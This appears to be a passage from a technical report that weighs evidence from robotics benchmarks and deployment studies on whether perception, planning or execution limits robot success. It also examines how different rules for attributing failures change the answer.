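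*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) tested the system that VAP-TAMP later outperformed. In ten homes, the robot made 171 attempts to pick up an object and drop it somewhere else, and 58.5% succeeded. When failures were grouped by module, manipulation failed most often. In rooms that nobody had tidied, it failed in 25% of attempts, compared with 15% for navigation, which includes looking up the object in the robot's memory of the room. When failures were grouped by individual cause, the most common was retrieving the wrong object from that memory (9.3%), followed by a difficult grasp pose (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%).

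One breakdown therefore points to manipulation and the other to perception. The manipulation failures also include grasps that failed because the object was transparent and the depth image was poor. Errors in task planning could not appear in either breakdown, because the robot always followed the same fixed sequence of steps.

*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that planning failures were the most common. Its system builds a physics simulation from a single colour and depth image. A vision-language model tests and revises actions in the simulation, and a real arm then carries them out. The arm attempted seven tasks, including stacking bowls and bending a rope into a U, ten times each and failed 20 of the 70 trials.

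The researchers defined a planning failure as finding no workable sequence of actions even after several revisions. Perception failures were mainly errors in reconstructing an object's shape from one view. Execution failures were actions that worked in the simulation but not in reality. Planning failures were especially common when the arm had to tip a box upright against another box. That task accounted for six of the 20 failures, so replacing it with an easier task might have changed the ranking of failure types.

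Perception errors caused most of the failures in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), which tested a robot that stocks supermarket shelves. The robot completed 61 of 70 tasks and handled more than 98% of 724 objects correctly. The paper traces eight of the nine failed tasks mainly to small errors in detecting the printed markers that the robot uses to find its position, and the ninth to losing sight of a marker. Every failure to pick an item came from misclassifying something in the image.

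The largest deployment study, *Stow* (2025), does not sort failures by cause. It describes an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelves in a working warehouse. People watched 100,000 attempts and recorded each outcome, such as success, damage, or an "unproductive" cycle in which the robot couldn't insert the item but kept hold of it. *Stow* does discuss causes for the two behaviours that only place items into free space, where failures came mainly from calibration errors and from uncertainty about the position and shape of the item in the gripper. These are perception problems, but these placements also require the least planning.

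The largest attempt to sort failures by cause is *Embodied First Exam* (November 2026). It analyses 4,772 failures from many sets of robot tasks and gives each one separate labels for the stage where it occurred, what happened and the root cause. A failure can have two root causes.

| Source | Robot and task | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | Robots picking items from a shelf | Rankings by 25 teams | Perception hardest, then grasping, then planning and control |
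| Liu, Orru and colleagues | Mobile robot moving objects in ten homes | 171 attempts, 58.5% successful | Manipulation first by module, wrong object retrieved first by single cause |
| *EmbodiedBench* | GPT-4o, simulated chores | 60 failures | Planning 55%, reasoning 41%, perception 4% |
| *EmbodiedBench* | GPT-4o, simulated arm | 50 failures | Planning 44%, perception 33% |
| Huang and colleagues | InternVL-2.5, simulated navigation | 60 tasks inspected | Perception 69% |
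| Liu, Yao and colleagues | Real arm, seven tasks | 20 failures in 70 trials | Planning most frequent |
| *From Pixels to Shelf* | Supermarket stocking robot | 9 failures in 70 tasks | Nearly all perception |
| *Stow* | Warehouse packing robot | 100,000 attempts | Sorted by outcome |
| *Embodied First Exam* | Many robots and tasks | 4,772 failures | "Cognitive" root causes in 28–38% of failures in three task sets, under 8% in ten others |

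### What the design of a test rules out

Some tests nearly rule out one kind of failure. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) gives language models the scene as a list of symbols, so a perception error can hardly occur. The models' most common errors are plans that can't be carried out, many of which are missing a step. The arm tasks in EmbodiedBench remove only part of the perception problem. The model receives the coordinates of every visible object and a numbered box around each one, but it still has to work out, for example, which box contains the star and which contains the moon, and it often gets this wrong.

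The choice of gripper can change the result just as much. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sorts failures by symptom. With a Franka arm, 38% of failures were timeouts, 27% lost grips, 20% collisions and 15% missed grasps. With three other arms, every failure was a missed grasp. Those arms had a suction gripper modelled as a rigid joint that forms on contact, so they couldn't drop anything, and their more cautious movements avoided collisions. A reader who saw just the second set of results might conclude that locating objects was the only problem.

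Some recorded failures aren't the robot's fault. *Imaginative World Modeling with Scene Graphs for Embodied Agent Navigation* (2025) estimates that labeling mistakes in one navigation test limit any robot's score to about 89%. The paper's system scored 65%, so up to a third of its failures may have come from these mistakes.

### One word for different failures

The categories also differ from study to study. RoboBench (2025) attributes 45% of the planning failures it analysed to "execution errors", which include missing steps in a plan. EmbodiedBench calls a missing step a planning error. In SIMPACT, an execution failure is a movement that goes wrong in the physical world. If a robot's plan leaves out the step of opening a cupboard door, the failure would count as execution in RoboBench and as planning in EmbodiedBench.

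The line between perception and planning is even less clear. EmbodiedBench classifies a misjudged object position as a perception error and a wrong gripper position as a planning error, but the first can cause the second. When a robot overshoots its target by taking three steps instead of two, the benchmark counts a planning error, even though the researchers partly blame poor estimates of distance. Nearly all the planning errors in the arm tasks were inaccurate movements of this sort. Counting half of them as perception errors would put perception ahead by 55% to 22%.

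Huang and colleagues count incorrect spatial relationships as perception errors and failures to infer spatial relations as reasoning errors, so a model that puts the mug on the wrong side of the cereal box could fall under either. SIMPACT has a similar problem with physical properties. Its vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction, and a wrong estimate can make a push succeed in simulation but fail on the real table. The researchers would call this an execution failure, although estimating mass and friction is perception in the broad sense.

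### Ten failed runs and three rules

Even researchers who agree on the categories can disagree about which error in a run to count. One rule is to label a failure by where it became visible. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) does this for a robot that packs bags into boxes, recording errors such as grasping several bags at once. This rule is practical for a VLA, which has no separate stages to inspect. But as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a failure that appears at one level may have started at another.

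A second rule is to attribute the failure to the first error. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly predicts how an object should move, but the gripper then slips. It classifies this as an execution failure because everything before the slip was correct. A third rule is to identify the single repair that would have made the run succeed.

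Suppose a kitchen robot fails ten times at putting a mug in a cupboard. Here "execution" covers the arm, the gripper and their controllers. Repairing perception means giving the planner correct facts, and repairing the planner means making it produce a correct plan from the facts it has.

| Run | What happened | Visible in | First error | Repair that saves the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot overlooks the door handle, and the planner finds no plan | Planning | Perception | Perception |
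| 2 | The robot counts one mug as two, and the planner runs out of time trying to reach the second | Planning | Perception | Perception |
| 3 | The robot takes the cereal box for a book, which does no harm, and the planner forgets to open the door | Planning | Perception | Planning |
| 4 | The robot misplaces the table's edge by 5 mm, which does no harm, and the planner runs out of time on a solvable problem | Planning | Perception | Planning |
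| 5 | The plan puts a box down in front of the cupboard, so the door can't open | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| 6 | The mug's position is off by 4 mm, which is within the clearance, but a worn finger pad lets it slip | Execution | Perception | Execution |
| 7 | A motor overheats and the arm stops | Execution | Execution | Execution |
| 8 | A worn finger pad lets the mug slip | Execution | Execution | Execution |
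| 9 | The mug's position is off by 15 mm, and a finger lands on the rim | Execution | Perception | Perception |
| 10 | A reflection looks like an obstacle, and the planner finds no plan. A worn finger pad would have dropped the mug anyway | Planning | Perception | None alone |

Under the first rule, planning is the main cause, with six failures to four for execution and none for perception. Perception is the main cause under the second rule, with seven failures. Under the third, perception, planning and execution tie at three each, and run 10 has no single cause, because the robot would still have dropped the mug with correct facts, and a new finger pad would not have helped while the planner's input still included an obstacle.

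The second rule looks unfair to perception because it counts the harmless errors in runs 3, 4 and 6. Without them, perception would still lead, but only with four failures to three each for planning and execution. The third rule's result depends on what the repaired part is allowed to do, so it isn't neutral either. A planner that could also order a closer look before each grasp would prevent the failure in run 9, and planning would then lead by four repairs to three. Chintalapudi and colleagues achieved most of their gains with this kind of planner.

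Counting first errors is also biased towards blaming the early stages. Suppose perception, planning and execution each succeed 80% of the time, and a run ends at its first error. Out of 100 runs, 20 fail at perception, 16 of the remaining 80 fail at planning, and about 13 of the remaining 64 fail at execution. Perception then accounts for 41% of the failures and execution for 26%, although the stages are equally reliable. Perfecting any one stage would raise the overall success rate from 51% to 64%.

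Only the third rule comes close to the definition of a bottleneck, and it's the hardest to apply. Researchers can find the visible failure in a video and often the first error in a log. But to learn whether a repair would have saved the run, they have to make the repair and run the trial again.

### What a count can show

A count of failures helps the builders of one robot decide what to inspect first. The supermarket team, for example, has a clear reason to work on marker detection. But the team's result is weak evidence of whether perception is hard, because the robot handled more than 98% of objects correctly. Perception can cause all of a robot's failures and still be very reliable if the robot rarely fails.

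Rates per attempt avoid this confusion. *OPA-Pack* (2025) reports that bad picking poses caused its packing robot to fail in 2% of picking attempts, and that errors in estimating an object's pose caused collisions in 4% of trials. Engineers can compare such rates with another robot's if the tasks are similar.

Counts also give every failure equal weight, although some have worse consequences than others in a warehouse. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which describes a test of about 17,000 picks, explains that a robot can try again if the item stays undamaged in its container. A person may have to remove an item that falls on the floor, and picking up two items at once causes errors later in the process. The most common cause of failure may therefore not be the most expensive one.

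Many of the samples are small. If planning caused 10 of 20 failures, its long-run share could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. The counts also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models make different mistakes. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) compares thirteen models and finds that newer ones from OpenAI and Qwen choose the wrong grasp orientation less often. All thirteen still have difficulty locating things precisely in space, and even the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a failure rate of 31.5% on this.

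The most serious limitation is that a cause's share of failures doesn't predict how much success would rise if that cause were removed. ESCA shows this with real data. InternVL-2.5 completed 142 of the 300 navigation tasks on its own and 155 with the scene graph. If the shares from the inspected tasks hold for all 300, perception failures fell from about 109 to 44, while other failures rose from about 49 to 101. There were roughly 65 fewer perception failures, but the model completed only 13 more tasks, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Most of the tasks where perception stopped being the cause of failure seem to have resembled run 10, with a second fault that caused failure once the first was gone.

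Neither count measures how many tasks the model would complete if it saw everything correctly, because the scene graph still contained mistakes. Measuring that requires giving the robot an error-free state. Read alone, the first count might lead someone to expect perfect perception to eliminate 69% of the failures, while the second would suggest that perception was a minor problem.

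## What happens when a robot is given the true state

Giving a robot the true state is the most direct test of whether perception is the bottleneck, provided that the task, the robot and the planner stay the same. A run with another serious fault still fails when perception is perfect, so this test identifies the failures that better perception alone can't prevent. A count of failures doesn't take those other faults into account.

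The dot in the BEHAVIOR-Spatial tests was a small version of this experiment, showing only which object was the target. A full version supplies every fact that matters for the task, and researchers have to decide which facts those are. A mug's exact centre, for example, doesn't show how far its handle sticks out. Full access to a simulator gives the robot too much, because it can also try out actions in simulation before taking them.

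### Ninety puzzles, with and without the simulator

In *RoboARC*, published in November, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 90 simulated tasks in which only a few motions work. The robots have to separate hooked metal pieces, take a spiked ball out of a cage, guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it, drive a bolt all the way in, assemble IKEA furniture, untie knots and fold blankets. If an agent's picture of the scene is slightly wrong, the robot usually gets stuck.

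Each task comes in two versions with the same scene, physics and definition of success. In the sensors-only version, the agent receives colour and depth images from calibrated cameras, the robot's joint readings and some contact forces. It writes its own perception software and gets one attempt. In the other version, the simulator runs on the agent's computer, so the agent can read the exact state, try motions and reset the scene between tries. It then submits one recorded motion for grading.

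The researchers tested seven agents, each of which attempted every task three times in both versions. An attempt could last about three hours.

| Agent | Sensors only | Simulator access | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 85.6% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.8% | 81.1% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30.7% | 73.3% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.3% | 80.7% | 2.8 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 31.5% | 4.5 |
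| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 5.6% | 10.7% | 1.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.1% | 4.4% | 1.1 |

Simulator access at least doubled the success rates of the four strongest agents. These agents can work out most of the motions when they have the exact state of the scene, which supports the view that perception is the bottleneck.

By contrast, the true state barely helped GLM 5.3 Flash (bottom row), which solved 11 of 270 runs with sensors and 12 with the simulator. Replacing GLM with GPT-6 Astra while keeping the same sensors added 38.5 percentage points, and also providing the true state brought the gain to 81.5. A laboratory that had only GLM would therefore conclude that perception hardly matters, although the Astra results suggest that it matters a great deal. Some of the 38.5 points may come from better perception, since Astra also writes better vision software.

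The gain also depends on the task. Astra's success rate in assembly was 85% with access to the simulator and 10% without it. It drove in every bolt with access and none from sensors, and some of those bolts have a clearance of only 0.075 mm. Its rates for untangling ropes and cords were much closer, at 62% and 51%. With or without simulator access, all seven agents failed three puzzles with a ring caught on a cord and one that required splicing two wires, so poor perception can't be the only obstacle in those four.

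### What the simulator provides besides the state

The 43-point gap between Astra's two scores can't all be attributed to perception, because an agent with the simulator can also practise. A successful run typically included seven rehearsals. Most of these runs involved little searching. In 64%, the agent calculated a series of positions for the robot to move through, tried them and corrected them over a few attempts. In another 31%, it used a motion planner, usually one it had written itself.

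Simulator access also removes most surprises during execution. The simulation is deterministic, so a motion that succeeds in rehearsal will succeed identically when the grader replays it. No real robot repeats a motion so precisely. When Wang and colleagues took a recorded solution to one of the ring puzzles and shifted each gripper's path by less than a tenth of a millimetre, the solution failed. A program that watched the scene and corrected the motion might have succeeded.

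On the other hand, the sensors-only version is easier than real perception because its depth images contain no noise, whereas a real camera would get noisier measurements from a glass or a polished pan. The gap in *RoboARC* therefore includes some things that aren't perception and leaves out some of the difficulty of perceiving a real kitchen.

Practice helps on real hardware too. Astra guided a loop along a real bent wire using three cameras, with no model of the wire. In the first four trials, the loop covered an average of 65% of the wire before touching it, and in the last four it covered 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 63%. The cameras didn't change between trials, so better sensors can't explain these gains.

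### Giving back one kind of information at a time

To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues added parts of the simulator's information to the sensors-only version of 15 puzzles. They could supply each object's pose, its exact shape, or both. They could also add the internal state, which includes the current positions of moving parts and whether the gripper is holding something, and allow unlimited resets. GPT-6 Astra attempted each puzzle three times in every condition (45 runs per condition).

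| Information added | Success with one attempt | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 42% |
| Poses | 29% | 51% |
| Shapes | 38% | 51% |
| Poses and shapes | 60% | 73% |
| Poses, shapes and internal state | 71% | 93% |

Poses alone added 4 percentage points and shapes alone added 13, but both together added 36. The reason is partly geometric. If p is a point on an object's surface, measured from the object's centre, its location in the room is

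x = t + R × p,

where t is the object's position and R is its rotation. The shape supplies p, and the pose supplies t and R. A robot that has to pass one part through another needs x, so an error in either can ruin the motion. With a perfect shape, a rotation error of 2° still misplaces a point 100 mm from the centre by 3.5 mm. Some of the hooked pieces in *RoboARC* have only 3 mm of clearance.

Shapes probably helped more than poses because the agent could use them to find the poses. If it has the exact shape of a part, it can turn a model of that part until it matches the depth image. Finding the shape from an exact pose is harder, because the agent still doesn't know the shape of the side that no camera can see.

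The series formula from the start of this report also predicts some interaction, because it multiplies the gains from separate stages. Poses multiplied the success rate by 1.18 and shapes by 1.55, so together they should have multiplied it by about 1.83, raising it to 45%. The actual rate was 60%, but with 45 runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains is stronger but still not conclusive, since the excess is 17.8 points with a standard error of 9.

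This result casts doubt on the idea of a single bottleneck, because the apparent bottleneck depends on how the system is divided into parts. Perfecting either pose estimation or shape estimation alone helps less than allowing resets, which added 18 points. If the two are counted together as perception, perfecting them helps twice as much as resets do. An experiment that supplies only poses could therefore make perception look unimportant when the robot still lacks the shapes it needs.

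The table also gives a better estimate of how much of the simulator's benefit comes from the state. Together, the state and resets add 69 points (top left of the table to bottom right). If the state comes first, it adds 47 points and resets add 22. If resets come first, they add 18 and the state adds 51. Either way, the state accounts for roughly 70% of the total on these puzzles.

That share doesn't apply to all 90 tasks, because the researchers chose the 15 from tasks that Astra had solved with the simulator and failed with sensors in earlier runs. This left out the tasks it failed both ways, where something other than perception caused the failure, and those it solved both ways, where its perception was already good enough. In the main test, the gap between Astra's success rates with the simulator and with sensors was 75 points on the chosen tasks, compared with 43 on the full set. All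 15 involve rigid objects, so they provide no evidence about cloth or rope, and four of them are versions of the same bolt task.

Chance also affected the selection. Astra had failed all 15 puzzles using sensor input when the researchers chose them, but it solved 24% when it tried again with no extra information. The comparisons in the table are still fair because they use this new rate as the baseline, not zero.

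Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, also attempted the 15 puzzles. It failed all 45 runs from sensors and succeeded in 1 of 15 when it had the poses, shapes and internal state. When it was also given resets, it failed all 15. This agent was therefore limited by its ability to choose and carry out the motion, apart from any limits in perception.

### Why the failure labels point elsewhere

Wang and colleagues also labelled thousands of failed attempts at individual steps. In the sensors-only version, 38% were execution errors, 25% were planning errors and only 5% were perception errors. Most of the rest had no clear cause or involved faults in the agent's code. From these labels alone, one would expect perfect perception to make little difference.

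The labels record what went wrong in an attempt, not what would have prevented it. If an agent misjudges the shape of a part, the error appears later as a collision or a slipping grip, and the researchers label it a planning or execution failure. An experiment in the same study shows how misleading it can be to label failures by where they become visible.

In one of Astra's failed runs, for example, two robot arms held a pair of hooked pieces, and the agent had to separate them. It built a model of the pieces from camera images, planned a route and began to move after about seven minutes. Contact stopped the motion four times over the next 82 minutes. After 94 minutes, the agent wrote that a fuller reconstruction "found a section of the bend that the earlier model missed". The pieces were still hooked together when time ran out.

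In a successful run of the same task, Astra didn't move for the first 30 minutes. It fitted a model to the depth images, found a path that freed the pieces but made the grippers collide, added the grippers to the model and planned again. It then separated the pieces in 20 minutes, checking the position of the hands after each short movement. Both perception and planning improved during the first 30 minutes, so the contrast doesn't show which mattered more.

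Judging by their own notes, the agents did measure positions much better than shapes. In the runs where the researchers could check an agent's estimates, its best estimate of a part's position was typically off by 1.5 mm, and its best estimate of the part's outer dimensions, given as a box around the part, was off by 13.9 mm on the worst side. But neither error was noticeably larger in failed runs than in successful ones. A box describes a bent hook only crudely, so an agent can get the box right and still miss the bend that matters. It may also succeed with an inaccurate box if the error is on a side that nothing has to pass.

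A different measurement agrees better with the experiment. For each type of task, the researchers identified the step that passes the main obstacle, such as getting the ball through the bars of the cage. With simulator access, agents that reached this step completed it 82% of the time, about as often as other steps of the same type (80%). Using sensors, they completed it 52% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This step was harder than the others only when the agents relied on their own sensors.

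The labels have some value because they show which problems remain when the state is exact. With full access to the simulator, planning and execution errors made up about three quarters of failed attempts, and almost none involved perception.

### Exact geometry without a workable motion

A classical planner is a purer test of planning, because it doesn't have to see anything or interpret an instruction. Wang and colleagues gave two standard sampling-based planners the exact geometry of 36 rigid puzzles and the final pose of the moving piece. They removed the robot from the scene, so the piece could float freely. The planners found a collision-free route in 17 puzzles, and the better planner reliably succeeded within a minute in only nine of those.

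In at least 14 of the 19 failures, the planner missed a route that is known to exist because the researchers' own solution to the puzzle contains one. Those puzzles are small enough to hold in two hands, but they have narrow gaps, and a planner that tests random positions will rarely pick one of the few that lead through. This is the same difficulty as in Reif's tunnels.

The researchers then asked whether a robot could carry out the routes. They started from the grasp used in their own solution and planned 31 routes for nine of the puzzles. None passed their checks. In 24, the arm would have had to reach too far or bend a joint past its limit, and in the other seven the robot would have hit the puzzle or the table. One route that failed the collision check still reached the goal when the researchers ran it.

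So perfect perception of the objects isn't enough, even for a robot whose planner can find a route for the piece. But the test handicaps planning in a way that a better design would not. It works out the piece's route before considering the arm, and it never changes the grasp to make an awkward route reachable. Task and motion planning exists largely to avoid this mistake. The coding agents, which could consider the whole problem, did far better with simulator access. On the 19 puzzles where the classical planners found no route, the four strongest agents succeeded in 199 of 228 runs.

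These results make the speed of modern motion planners look less decisive. A planner that solves a shelf-reaching problem in a fraction of a millisecond may still be unable to separate two pieces that are hooked together. But few household chores involve this kind of puzzle, though threading a belt through its loops comes closer than putting away a mug.

### Programs tested with perfect and imperfect perception

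*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with simpler tasks, such as lifting a cube, stacking two cubes and wiping up a spill. It tested 12 language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote a program to control the robot, using commands that the researchers provided. In the S1 tier, those commands used the true object poses and outlines from the simulator. In S2, the same kind of high-level commands relied on vision networks working from colour and depth images.

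Average success was higher in S1 than in S2, as the perception thesis predicts. The researchers describe S1 as an upper bound on what the models could achieve with perfect perception. But this bound applies only to these commands, because a different set might let the same model do better, or make better use of imperfect perception.

The other tiers show how much the commands matter. S3 and S4 keep the vision networks but replace the high-level commands with basic ones, so the model has to calculate joint angles and turn image outlines into positions itself. S4 also removes the examples of how to use the commands. Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, the companion summary of *CaP-X* for general readers, reports that weaker models gained the most between S4 and S1.

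Only the last step, from S2 to S1, replaces perception with the true state, so this finding need not contradict *RoboARC*, where the weakest model gained almost nothing. The earlier steps make programming easier, and many of the weaker models' programs wouldn't run when they had to use the basic commands. The whole rise from S4 to S1 therefore includes the benefit of easier programming as well as that of perfect perception.

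A separate experiment in *CaP-X* held perception constant and improved only the programs. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, by trial and error on three tasks with the true state available, then tested it with ordinary, imperfect perception.

| Task, tested with imperfect perception | Before training | After training | Program written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
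| Lifting a cube | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stacking cubes | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wiping up a spill | 30% | 93% | 100% |

Average success rose from 20% to 72% with no improvement in the vision networks. On a real arm, success rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking. For this small model, writing a suitable program was clearly a larger obstacle than perception. The researchers tested the model on the same tasks it had practised, so the result doesn't show that it became a better planner in general.

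People wrote the programs in the last column and revised them over many trials, using the same vision networks as the model. Their stacking program still failed 27% of the time, so better programming of this kind would leave some failures. Those failures could come from misperception, slips during execution or the lack of a second attempt. Only running the same program with the true state would separate perception from the other causes.

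Fu and colleagues used the true state in training so that correct programs would not be penalized for perception errors. If a correct program fails because a vision network gets a cube's position wrong, the training procedure treats the program as a bad one. Supplying the true state during training can therefore be worthwhile even for a robot that will never have it afterwards.

### Why more pictures made some models worse

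*CaP-X* also tested models that could write several programs in a row and correct their mistakes. In the simplest version, a model received only the printed output and error messages from its last program. It could, for instance, print an object's estimated position and check whether the object had moved. Most models succeeded more often with this feedback.

The researchers then added the current camera image. Success fell, even though the model now had more information about the scene. When a separate vision-language model turned the images into text, success rose above its level with printed output alone. The text described the scene, what had changed since the previous step and whether the robot had finished the task.

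The camera was the same in both cases, so missing sensor data doesn't explain the lower score with raw images. Fu and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn to combine computer code with pictures of a robot at work. In this report's terms, that is still a perception problem, because the model had the sensor readings but didn't turn them into a useful estimate of the state.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions for all the models, so weaker models benefited from a stronger model's vision. The descriptions also included a judgement about whether the task was complete, which both describes the scene and helps a model decide what to do next. And the models date from 2025 or earlier. The agents in *RoboARC* work directly with images, and the strongest can inspect a picture, measure objects in it and write a program based on the measurements.

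Text descriptions of the scene and repeated attempts could also make up for poor commands. With both, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic commands than it did with high-level commands and a single attempt. As in *RoboARC*, the number of attempts affects the results enough that a fair test of perception has to keep it fixed.

### When the sensor-only teams won

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge seems to contradict these experiments. Teams built controllers for a simulated robot that had to carry out 50 household tasks. In one track, the robot could use only its sensors, while in the other, teams could also use information from the simulator, such as the exact positions of objects.

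BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks 18 entries by a score that gives partial credit for completing some of a task's goals. The top four used only sensors.

| Entry | Information allowed | Score on the held-out test | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | Sensors only | 0.26 | 12.4% |
| Comet, NVIDIA Research | Sensors only | 0.25 | 11.4% |
| SimpleAI Robot | Sensors only | 0.16 | 10.8% |
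| The North Star, Huawei | Sensors only | 0.12 | 7.6% |
| Embodied Intelligence | Simulator information | 0.09 | 5.2% |

Giving a robot the true state can't make it perform worse if it can ignore the extra information. The difference must therefore come from something else, and the most obvious candidate is the controllers. The winning team started from π0.5, an earlier relative of the π0.7 model described above. π0.5 has no built-in way to use a list of coordinates. A team building its controller around exact coordinates would have had to give up much of the model's training or find a way to feed the coordinates into the model.

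The result also depends on which entries are compared. On the public validation tasks, for which all 18 entries have scores, the median score was 0.075 for the three entries in the track that allowed simulator information and 0.009 for the 15 sensor-only entries. The best sensor-only team beat the best team with simulator information, but the typical sensor-only team did much worse than the typical team with it. Neither comparison measures the value of perception, because the entries also differed in team, method and amount of effort.

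The 5.2% completion rate is more informative. It was the best result by any team that could get the location of everything from the simulator. Even with perfect information about the state, a robot can't do housework without a controller that can use it. GLM's row in *RoboARC* supports the same conclusion, but these tasks are much closer to ordinary life. The result is only weak evidence of how much a strong controller would gain from the true state, because the teams with the strongest controllers didn't enter that track.

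Two of the BEHAVIOR tasks also appear in *CaP-X*, where they show how seeing and moving depend on each other in a home. In one, a robot had to find a radio and pick it up from a table. With a program written by a person, it came within a metre of the radio in 88% of trials but completed the task in only 36%. Once the robot was close, the radio often went out of the camera's view or became hidden behind something else. Fu and colleagues' coding agent moved the robot to get a better view and completed the task in 56% of trials, but each method had only 25 trials, so the improvement could be due to chance. Either giving the robot the true state or improving its plan could fix the problem of losing sight of the radio, as with the cleaning supplies hidden behind cardboard boxes.

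### A smaller gap on the road

In simulated driving, the gap between planners with and without the true state has almost closed. Bench2Drive, a test introduced in 2024, has 220 short routes with difficult situations such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in. Its driving score goes up to 100 and falls when a car breaks a rule, hits something or fails to finish the route. PDM-Lite, a planner that uses hand-written rules and reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, scores about 97. UniAD, a network that drives using cameras, scored about 46 when the test came out.

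*LEAD* (2025) describes a sensor-based network, TransFuser v6, that had reached 95 by the end of 2025. This shows that a car without the true state can come close to one that has it, at least in a simulator whose scenes resemble the training data. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because PDM-Lite and the two networks choose their actions in different ways. A car also needs less precision than a robot taking apart a puzzle, since an error of a few centimetres in another car's position rarely matters and a good drive involves no contact.

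Part of the improvement came from limiting how the teacher used the true state. Networks like TransFuser learn by imitating a teacher, an expert planner that has the simulator's information. The teacher may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The network sees only the van, so it has to learn from braking that has no visible cause. The teacher for TransFuser v6 was limited in what it could take into account, so its decisions depended more on things the network could also see.
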